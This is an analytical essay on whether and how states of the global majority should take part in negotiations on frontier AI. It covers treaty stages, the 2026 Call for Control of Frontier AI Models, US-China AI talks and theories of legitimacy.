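# Global-majority participation in international negotiations on advanced AI

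## What is being negotiated and who is absent

In international negotiations on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), governments try to agree on rules for the most capable general-purpose AI systems, also called frontier AI, and their successors. Companies in a few countries, above all the United States and China, build these systems. Most other states will be affected by them but have had little part in writing the rules proposed so far.

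Many of those states belong to the global majority, meaning the peoples and states of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, which are home to more than four-fifths of humanity. Geographically, the term includes China, one of the two powers whose conduct matters most for advanced AI, as well as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are richer than most of Europe. A list of signatories can therefore include several members of the global majority and still leave out nearly every poor country.

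A treaty binds the states that ratify it, meaning those that formally consent to it, often after a vote in parliament. Declarations, summit communiqués and company pledges are not legally binding. Governments have produced many documents on AI since 2019, but almost all are non-binding. The main exception is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It obliges its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is in use, but sets no special limits on the most capable systems. The Council's 46 members negotiated it with the European Union and eleven other states, which included Argentina, Mexico and Japan but no African country.

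### How states make a treaty

Treaty-making usually runs through six stages. The later a country joins, the less it can influence the treaty, until the end, when its influence rises slightly.

| Stage | What states settle | What a latecomer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Whether the problem calls for a treaty, and how to describe it | Almost everything |
| Mandate | The forum, the scope, who may take part, the voting rule, the deadline | Scope and seats, until the decision on the mandate |
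| Drafting | The articles, usually from a chair's text | Wording within the agreed scope; new articles only with allies |
| Adoption | The final text, by consensus or by vote | Single phrases, if its refusal would break consensus |
| Ratification | Whether each state will accept the text | Nothing in the text; it can attach reservations where the treaty allows them, or stay out |
| Implementation | Budgets, technical annexes, inspections, amendments, protocols | Details, some of them important, through its vote as a party |

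The mandate is the stage that small foreign ministries most often underrate. It is a formal decision, such as a United Nations (UN) General Assembly resolution, that opens negotiations and sets what they may cover. In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly told a committee to write a binding instrument on plastic pollution that would address the "full life cycle" of plastic. Governments that want limits on plastic production have cited those words ever since, while several oil producers have argued for a narrow reading. By the time a state arrived for the drafting, the mandate had already set the terms of this argument.

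A state's power to block text at adoption depends largely on the voting rule. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting unless it chooses another rule. A delegation that objects to a sentence can hold it up alone under consensus, but needs more than a third of the votes under the two-thirds rule. Even after the text is final, a group of states has some power through ratification if the treaty has a participation threshold, a number or kind of states that must ratify before it takes effect.

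A framework convention sets general duties and leaves the harder details to later protocols, each negotiated separately. The discussion paper *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes this form for advanced AI, with a protocol for each global challenge. A state that missed the convention's negotiation could still help negotiate the protocols, though it would have to work within the convention's definitions and voting rules.

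### Proposals and negotiations in December 2026

No treaty on advanced AI appeared to have a negotiating mandate in early December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. On 22 September, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye told the General Assembly that a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and urged countries to move faster toward a UN convention, which suggests that negotiations had not begun (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). In their most prominent statement that autumn, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, governments only asked states to explore a new institution. The Call creates no UN agency or compulsory testing regime, and governments would still have to negotiate the details (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

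There are many proposals for international agreements on AI, often from people who do not represent states. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of the leading AI developers, asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). With less than a month left before that deadline, governments had not concluded an agreement. In July 2026 company staff published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking governments to help build the tools to slow AI development should that ever become necessary. Pacing here means deliberately slowing the development of advanced AI so that safety work and oversight can keep up. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists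 of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

A French-led declaration in November came somewhat closer to an agreement between states. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists those who signed it on 9 November as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway and the heads of ten AI companies. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* adds Japan to the early endorsers. The signatories promised a common framework for managing risk, accountability for everyone involved in AI, and shared early warning of serious incidents. They also planned a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, which would let officials in countries without a testing laboratory compare models. The commitments are all voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law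 professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up, though he had nothing against the text.

Treaty-making on advanced AI is still at the agenda stage, when countries that join late have lost the least. There will be many opportunities to propose a mandate in 2027. Jahangir and Hendrix list a UN dialogue on AI governance in New York on 3 and 4 May, a summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June, and a British G20 presidency that will seek a single set of global principles.

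### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call on 21 September 2026, as the General Assembly's high-level week began. The official text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These must include mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
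2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification (the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement) and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

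The second demand could benefit the global majority most, but it is also the vaguest about who would pay. The third would normally require a treaty because it calls for an institution with powers of verification. It does not specify who would define the thresholds that determine when the institution could act.

Twenty countries and the European Commission signed at launch. News reports give other totals, mostly because the text carries 22 names, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya and South Africa were the only African states to sign, and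 no Latin American, Caribbean or Pacific island state did.

Several large powers were also missing: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). Absence does not always mean exclusion, because the organisers left the text open for any leader to endorse and some governments disagree with its direction. Argentina's president, for example, told the General Assembly that his country would not regulate AI before harm occurs.

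Nine more countries signed shortly after the launch, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*, which does not name them but notes that neither the United States nor China had joined. Added to the Finnish count, that makes 29 countries, so the regional tallies above hold only for launch day.

Leaders met again online on 28 October to discuss next steps. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot scheme in which interested countries would report AI incidents, including near misses, to each other, much as aviation authorities do. Even a pilot could shape later agreements, because the states that run it will have to decide what counts as a serious incident, and negotiators tend to start from definitions that already work somewhere.

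cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, attacked the whole approach. He said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He argued that the European Union and the US government could act at once by enforcing existing European rules and laws against computer intrusion, with prison terms or fines in the billions for those responsible. He is right that treaties are slow, but his remedy would leave the rules to two jurisdictions and give every other state even less say than the Call does.

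### The United States and China

The United States has refused central control of AI by international bodies. At a Security Council debate in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told members that his country rejected all efforts by such bodies to take centralised control of AI or govern it globally. President Donald Trump has since declared opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", in words that VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

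The United States nonetheless held a first dialogue on AI with China in September 2026, as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a standing dialogue and set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official statements side by side, and their wording nearly matches. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

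Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents either side must report, or what should follow an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither subject.

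The leaders then met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump, back in Washington on 20 November, announced that he and Xi would set "some joint guardrails, the two of us", without saying what these would be or when negotiations on them would start. The same day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding. The public record of the outcome consists of these two spoken American accounts. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November.

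These accounts are thin, but they suggest that Washington objects less to limits on AI than to forums where other states have a vote. The administration shows the same preference at home, where it has its own accord with AI companies. On 3 December it met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Those controls would govern models that people use worldwide, but no foreign governments took part in the meeting. At his press conference on 20 November, Trump also announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres outside the United States. If he carries that out, countries that hoped to host American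 compute (the chips and data centres on which AI runs) will lose a good deal without having been party to any talks.

### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The usual measure of absence from AI governance is a pair of numbers: seven countries took part in all the major initiatives and 118 took part in none. The source is *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 experts, which appeared in September 2024. The experts checked the UN's 193 member states against seven initiatives from outside the UN:

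- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe convention (2022 to 2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI safety summit, in Britain (2023)
- the ministerial statement of its successor in Seoul (2024)

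The seven countries in every initiative counted were the G7 members: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. No other country could have qualified, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement that only members could join. The figure of 118 countries in none of the initiatives is more informative. It includes 48 of Africa's 54 states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. But the count left out regional initiatives and the UN's own work, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021, so it overstates those countries' absence from discussions of AI.

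Both numbers are out of date. About 60 countries endorsed the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, though the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Later that year, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue open to every member state, so all of them now have a formal place in at least one forum.

Only two of the twenty countries that signed the Call for Control at launch, Bahrain and Kazakhstan, were among the 118 that had been in none of the initiatives the Advisory Body counted. Kenya and South Africa also signed, but they were already among the six African states in at least one initiative, so the Call added no new African government at launch. Participation changed more among the seven countries that had been in every initiative, of which only Canada and Germany signed. The Advisory Body's count did not measure influence, since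 a state whose minister endorsed a finished declaration at a summit counted the same as one that had spent two years in a drafting group.

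## Whether a legitimate agreement needs the global majority

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has that right. They note that disputes over a body such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) are usually normative, because critics are denying that it has the right to rule, whatever other people believe.

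A treaty on advanced AI could have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Governments might resent a fair treaty, or accept an unfair one because their officials lacked time to read all of it. Someone who says an agreement would lack legitimacy without Africa may mean that Africans have a right to take part, which is a moral claim. They may also be predicting that African governments and publics would reject the result, which can be checked against surveys and the historical record.

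An agreement can earn legitimacy through its procedure (who took part, how they decided, how much the public could see) or through its results, such as fewer accidents and a fair division of costs. If the United States and China privately agreed on limits that prevented a disaster, the legitimacy of their agreement would rest mostly on its results. If a UN convention had 193 parties but no effect on any AI laboratory, its legitimacy could come only from its procedure.

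### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane, a political scientist, wanted a test of legitimacy that real institutions could pass. They rejected both the view that the consent of states is enough and the view that a global body must be as democratic as a good national government. Their essay is about bodies such as the WTO, the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council, which make rules and impose consequences for breaking them. An agency that could inspect data centres or stop a training run would govern in this sense, whereas a voluntary declaration on AI hardly does, so the question of legitimacy becomes more pressing as a treaty's powers grow.

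The table lists their requirements, with examples of how each might apply to AI.

| Requirement | Meaning | Possible application to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing consent of democratic states | Without the continuing agreement of democracies that respect rights, there is a strong presumption against the institution | Parties reaffirm the treaty at fixed intervals |
| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence | Sanctions do not cut off AI services on which hospitals depend |
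| Comparative benefit | It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide to a significantly greater degree | The treaty reduces risk more than national laws and company pledges could |
| Institutional integrity | Its conduct broadly matches its own procedures and goals | Inspectors apply the same test to American, Chinese and Indian developers |
| Openness to outside criticism | Outsiders can obtain its information, demand reasons and contest its goals, including the question of whom it answers to | Researchers in every region can check the safety evidence |

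Buchanan and Keohane deliberately set this standard lower than justice. People disagree about what global justice requires, and if they supported only perfectly just institutions, they would have no institutions to help make the world more just. Buchanan and Keohane treat moral acceptability, benefit and integrity as matters of degree, so an institution that satisfies them more fully has a stronger claim to legitimacy.

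The list does not include participation by everyone. According to a footnote in the essay, legitimacy does not at present require everyone an institution affects to take part in judging its goals and policies. But much of the standard is hard to meet with a narrow membership. Several of the largest democracies, including India, Indonesia and Brazil, belong to the global majority. Critics outside an institution also need a way to reach it. The essay gives the example of the World Bank, which has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors, but this did little for the people living under its rules.

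Buchanan and Keohane's standard also counts against treating a forum as legitimate simply because it is universal. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world is represented. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he added that 111 of the countries at the UN's first dialogue on AI governance, in July, had never joined any discussion on AI. That claim leaves out UNESCO's work on AI ethics. Buchanan and Keohane would credit the UN for its breadth but also examine its conduct. Two of their examples of damaged legitimacy are UN bodies with broad membership or oversight: the Human Rights Commission, which Libya chaired in 2003, and the Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq, where more than half the participating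 companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

### A say for the people whom the rules affect

The most common argument for including the global majority is a moral one:

1. People have a right to a say in rules that seriously affect their important interests.
2. Rules on advanced AI will seriously affect people in every country.
3. Therefore people in every country have a right to a say in those rules.

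Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, who co-hosted the November summit with Guterres, said there that small countries often get no chance to give their view on "the rules that affect them". An interviewer asked her whether a laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and added that the power to stop using a system had to be a condition of buying it. Barbados has banks that could be attacked but no frontier laboratory to regulate, and on its own it has little power to make a foreign company accept liability or a kill switch.

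Other governments have made similar claims. *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council in September that developing countries should not merely receive norms they had too little part in shaping. The chair of that year's General Assembly debate counted 128 delegations that spoke about AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that a handful of large economies cannot decide AI governance alone.

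Few people now dispute that advanced AI will affect every country. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors, points out that a small number of people in a few companies are already making choices with worldwide effects, including whether to build systems that vastly surpass human abilities. Sam Altman, who heads one of those companies, OpenAI, told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He proposed a role for governments accountable to the public, but the American government alone could fill that role.

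The moral principle is harder to defend in its general form. A rise in American interest rates can push up the cost of Ghana's debt, but hardly anyone thinks Ghana should vote at the Federal Reserve. Defenders can reply that the principle covers only the gravest interests, such as survival, and that advanced AI threatens those interests if the warnings about it are right. This limit is reasonable, but it makes the argument stronger for rules on catastrophic risk than for, say, technical standards on labelling AI-generated images.

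It is also unclear how much of a say people should have, which could mean anything from a chance to comment on a draft to a veto. Buchanan and Keohane reject an equal vote for everyone because, they argue, the world has no political community that could hold such a vote and no global free press or civil society to scrutinize it. They also reject leaving decisions to democratic governments, which tend to be richer than others and answer to their own voters, and so could serve their publics faithfully while harming the world's poorest people. The moral argument therefore supports giving people in every region a dependable way to have their interests considered and to contest decisions, but it does not establish that all 193 UN members must take part in drafting.

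Including more people usually takes time, and advanced AI may not allow much. Cass-Beggs and his co-authors propose that a core group of states first adopt a safety protocol, which would later apply to everyone. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, worries that if small, like-minded groups are left to settle norms, the rest of the world might not have time to wait for institutions to follow.

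Buchanan and Keohane allow that, in an emergency, an institution that fails one or two of their substantive tests might still be legitimate if no feasible alternative exists, if the world would be in a grim state without it, and if it is able and willing to correct the fault. They did not have exclusion from drafting in mind, but their conditions fit it well. A group of states that invoked urgency would have to show that it had no time to consult others, which is doubtful while treaty-making is still at the agenda stage. It would also have to show that it meant to correct the exclusion, for instance by writing into the protocol a date for admitting new parties and a right for them to reopen its terms. With such provisions, urgency can justify starting with a few states, but it does not entitle them to keep control after the emergency has passed.

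### The consent of states

A legal argument reaches a similar conclusion by another route:

1. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it.
2. An agreement on advanced AI must bind states in the global majority.
3. Therefore the agreement needs the consent of those states.

It is settled law under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent. This rule does not determine how many states an AI agreement must bind in order to work. Even if it must bind nearly all of them, the need for their consent does not establish that they must help draft it, which supporters of the argument often want to show. A state can consent to a text that others wrote, and states regularly join treaties decades after the drafting conference.

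Rules can also reach a country without any treaty. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) makes this central to its case against the present arrangements, and describes the "Brussels Effect", by which European Union rules spread abroad because companies want to sell in the European market. The EU's data protection law spread this way and its AI Act is having a similar effect, although critics have warned that such rules may fit badly with other countries' economies, social norms and enforcement capacity. On this view, companies matter as much as regulators, because Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set standards in practice through what they build, and other countries must adapt to products designed for someone else. The formal right to refuse a treaty gives a country little protection against either kind of pressure.

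Refusing an agreement can harm a state so much that it has no real choice. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak state joins the WTO voluntarily when staying out would do it serious harm, and they cite research finding that poor countries' consent in the Uruguay Round of trade talks (1986 to 1994) was merely nominal. Something similar could happen with AI. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the Barbados summit by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets. Eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders had signed the Call by then. If a large group of rich countries applied that condition to AI suppliers in poorer ones, the suppliers' governments might sign up too, and their signatures would be weak evidence that they thought the rules fair. Consent carries more weight when a state helped to shape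 the terms or could have rejected them without serious harm.

In *Voice and Access in AI*, a white paper from the Oxford Martin School, Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024) look for terms that both the leading AI states and the countries now excluded might accept. They call the excluded group the "Global AI Majority" and include parts of Eastern Europe in it. They trace its exclusion to weak digital infrastructure, concentrated power over AI development, data mostly in English and an uneven distribution of talent. They also take seriously the reasons that leading states give for restricting access. Advanced AI is dual-use, meaning that the same system can serve civilian and military or criminal ends. They propose combining aligned interests, participatory institutions and safety assurance, so that countries gain access while the leading states keep some protection against misuse. This makes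 the case for participation practical as well as moral, because the leading states want limits on dangerous uses, the others want access and influence, and each side has something to offer.

A government's consent is also a poor guide to what its people want if they cannot vote it out. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an illegitimate government has no legitimacy to pass on to an international body. Defenders of consent reply that requiring it at least protects weak states from strong ones, but Buchanan and Keohane think this protection does not justify giving tyrannies a veto. They add that weak states generally have more to fear from what powerful states do outside institutions than from their dominance inside them.

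Their own solution, a presumption in favour of consent by rights-respecting democracies, fits AI awkwardly. It would give great weight to the consent of Barbados or Ghana and none to that of China, whose laboratories an effective agreement must cover. Consent can lend an agreement moral authority and bring the consenting government's own conduct under control. An authoritarian government's consent can do only the second. Leaving such a government out would not give its citizens a voice either. Where people cannot speak through their government, negotiators can still hear from independent researchers, journalists and exiles, though none of these can ratify a treaty.

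### Knowledge that drafters lack

The case for participation need not rest on rights at all. It can rest on the quality of the text:

1. Drafters need to know how AI works and fails in the places where their rules will apply.
2. People in the excluded countries have some of this knowledge, and the drafters do not.
3. The drafters will not get it reliably unless those people take part.
4. Therefore drafters need those people to take part if they want good rules.

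Mottley made this argument about international institutions in general two years before the Barbados summit. In remarks published by the Barbados Prime Minister's Office (2024), she said that people often make decisions affecting small island states without knowing the implications. She argued that someone at the table could stop an innocent decision with awful consequences before it took effect. Small states need this more than large ones, she said, because most "don't have a buffer for error".

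There are many ways to make such mistakes with AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards or an understanding of the local context, as well as from frontier models. For example, some models are less safe in languages for which developers have little data.

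People in different places also identify different risks. Okolo and Raji compare the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI uses by level of risk from minimal to unacceptable, with the strategy that the African Union released in July 2024. The African strategy instead groups risks by type into environmental harm, faults in the systems themselves such as bias, wider effects such as unemployment, and harm to African values. The environmental group includes electronic waste and the water that data centres consume. Okolo and Raji connect this emphasis with Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil. The EU's act gives these environmental harms much less prominence, although a European drafter could have thought of them too.

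The argument from local knowledge is weaker for the most extreme risks. To decide how capable a model must be to be dangerous, negotiators mainly need evidence from inside the laboratories, and a ministry in Accra has no more of that than one in Lisbon. Local knowledge becomes important again when they consider the effects of restricting a model. If a treaty let an agency suspend one, someone would have to know which clinics, banks and tax offices would stop working in countries that had no substitute.

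A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that participation is necessary, since drafters could commission studies or hold consultations, which cost less than a seat for every country. Mottley's remarks suggest the best reply. A study covers only the questions in its terms of reference, while a person in the room can object to a clause that nobody else had recognised as a problem. This is a good reason to have people from many regions present throughout the drafting, but a weaker reason to have 193 delegations, because a few well-informed people could catch most of the mistakes.

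### Researchers and whom they represent

Diplomats know their instructions and the language of treaties, but on AI they will also have to judge technical claims, such as whether a test can detect a dangerous ability or whether a company's safety report supports its conclusion. Buchanan and Keohane give a general reason why diplomats need help from outside government. Insiders know more about an institution than outsiders do, so people with different interests from the institution's need to check its claims. They argue that a buyer is entitled to assume the worst about a used car if the seller won't let a mechanic look at it, and they compare a secretive institution to that seller.

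They also think that scattered critics can restrain insiders. Officials cannot know which researcher knows what, or when someone will put the pieces together, so they have a reason to behave well all the time. The effect is weaker if all the critics know one another. If nearly everyone able to evaluate a frontier model works in the United States, China or Britain, a government elsewhere has to rely on those evaluators, who may all miss the same problems.

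Okolo and Raji describe how hard it is to build that ability elsewhere. They report that 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with a world average of 67 per cent, and that the United States has almost half the world's data centres. Many universities in the global majority lack computing resources and specialised staff, and companies in richer countries can outbid them for the researchers they train. This creates a cycle in which countries with little AI research have little influence over the rules, and the rules others write do little to bring research to them.

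Having such experts does not settle whom they represent. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished between resembling people, acting on their behalf, and being authorised by and accountable to them. A Kenyan computer scientist on an international panel resembles other Kenyans in some respects and may work hard for their interests, but nobody in Kenya elected her or can dismiss her. Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI serve in a personal capacity for good reason, since having to follow a government's instructions would make them less useful as scientists.

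Where experts live also matters. Okolo works in Washington, and Raji, a licensed Nigerian lawyer, is a doctoral student in Illinois. Their evidence is no weaker for that, and emigrants often know both places well, but an organiser who fills a regional seat with someone based in North America does not necessarily involve the region's institutions. Class and education matter too. *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy* (2022), by Lisa Dellmuth and colleagues, compared surveys of elites and ordinary citizens in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. Elites generally had more confidence in international organisations than the public did, so experts who find a treaty acceptable may misjudge how people at home will see it.

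An expert also has no single regional view to convey, because positions within the global majority differ. In July 2026, two networks of civil society groups from developing countries denounced the emerging AI order as lacking legitimacy. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that they wanted a global moratorium on selling and using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as remote biometric recognition. They also wanted a public facility to give researchers in developing countries access to shared compute. Argentina's president, by contrast, opposes regulating AI before it does harm.

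It is sensible to keep the roles of experts and governments separate. A researcher from a region can provide evidence, test others' claims and advise a delegation, but the delegation answers to a government, and only the government can consent. Organisers who present experts' attendance as proof that a region has agreed to something are claiming an authority that the experts do not have.

### Compliance with rules that others wrote

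The last of the four arguments is a prediction about behaviour:

1. Governments and people comply less with rules that they regard as an imposition.
2. They tend to regard rules as an imposition when they had no part in making them.
3. Therefore an agreement that excludes the global majority will secure less compliance there.

Buchanan and Keohane offer a reason to expect the first of these tendencies. Self-interest changes with circumstances and threats lose credibility, so support that rests on moral reasons may last longer. There is also experimental evidence from Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010). They had people play a game in which each player could gain by refusing to cooperate. The players voted on a rule to penalise such refusals, and a computer sometimes overrode the vote at random. The same rule produced more cooperation when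 the players had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, even after the researchers accounted for the possibility that groups that vote for such a rule are more cooperative to begin with. This is clean evidence that choosing a rule can change behaviour, but the players were individuals in a laboratory, and a foreign ministry has very different reasons for keeping or breaking a treaty.

States obey rules they had no part in writing when disobedience carries serious penalties. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, has about 40 members, yet more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Many did so because being on its list of deficient countries makes banking with the rest of the world harder. A group of states that controlled the supply of advanced chips could apply similar pressure on AI. But such pressure mainly secures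 compliance that inspectors can see. Governments can pass the required law and then neglect to enforce it, which would seriously weaken any AI agreement that relied on them to report incidents or monitor their own data centres.

Survey experiments give a better idea of whether exclusion makes people regard rules as illegitimate. In these experiments, researchers describe an institution or agreement to a large sample and vary the description at random, so differences in the answers must come from the features that varied. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg ran one in four countries in different regions of the world for *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019). They varied how democratic, expert and fair an organisation was in its procedure and performance, for bodies dealing with economics, security and climate. Procedure and performance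 each affected how legitimate people thought the organisation was. The range of qualities that mattered was broadest for economic bodies, narrower for security bodies and narrowest for climate bodies.

*Do Citizens Evaluate International Cooperation Based on Information About Procedural and Outcome Quality?* (2020), by Thomas Bernauer, Steffen Mohrenberg and Vally Koubi, also suggests that people judge international cooperation by both its procedures and its outcomes. The two studies undercut a view common among officials, that the public cares only whether an institution gets results.

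An earlier experiment tested more directly whether the number of participating countries affects public support. In *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. Support was higher for agreements that included more countries, cost less and divided the costs fairly, and these preferences were similar in all four countries. Wide participation could therefore increase support for an agreement among voters in rich countries too. But Bechtel and Scheve did not test whether support depended on who had written the agreement, and their respondents may simply have wanted other countries to pay their share.

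None of the three experiments was about AI, and their results are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. A respondent may have just read that an organisation consults widely, but most people never learn how a treaty was made. The effect in real life probably depends on whether politicians and journalists tell them. Public opinion also affects compliance only through governments, and some governments can ignore it. The evidence for the compliance argument is therefore moderate on what publics prefer and weaker on what states will do.

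Supporters of a small agreement can cite the same experiments, because performance also affected people's judgements. An agreement that a few states made in private might win acceptance later by preventing accidents. This argument has some merit, especially if the founders publish their evidence and open the membership early. But nobody knows at the signing whether the agreement will work. Successful prevention is also hard to see, so if the agreement does work, the public may conclude that the danger was never serious.

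Chesterman's essay warns about relying on results. Some international lawyers defended NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo as "illegal but legitimate" because they thought its purpose justified breaking the rules. Russia later cited their arguments to defend its annexation of Crimea and its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. States that bypass a fair procedure on AI because they trust their own judgement would set a precedent for other states that are just as confident but have worse intentions.

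## How many states an agreement needs in order to work

Whether an agreement works is a separate question from whether it is fair. A treaty that every state helped to write would still fail if the company it most needed to restrain moved to a country that had not signed it.

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty must get states to join, get them to comply, and require them to change their conduct substantially. It is easy to achieve one or two of these. Almost every state joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and complied with it perfectly, but the convention did not require them to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did require some states to make cuts, but the United States stayed out, and Canada, which had agreed to a 6 per cent cut, was about 30 per cent above its target in 2005. The same test suits AI agreements,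 and the number of signatories measures only whether states join.

### The case for a small group

An agreement between two states is attractive because AI capability is so concentrated. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column from autumn 2026, describes China as the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability. If so, the two countries could together halt most of the dangerous work, and each additional party would bring new objections while adding little safety. Two governments may also be able to agree to more than a large group could. Each might admit the other's inspectors to its data centres in return for the same access, but neither would readily admit inspectors from 190 other countries.

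The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, has published a full draft agreement. The agreement would aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council. Other states with significant power, or with particular leverage over AI development, might join the council later. The drafters want few parties to have a say over amendments so that the rules can change quickly.

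A paper from the Stanley Center, an American foundation, makes a more general case for starting with the major powers. It argues that international institutions fail because major states disagree about how to tackle shared problems, and that reforms that put wider participation first will therefore probably increase deadlock.

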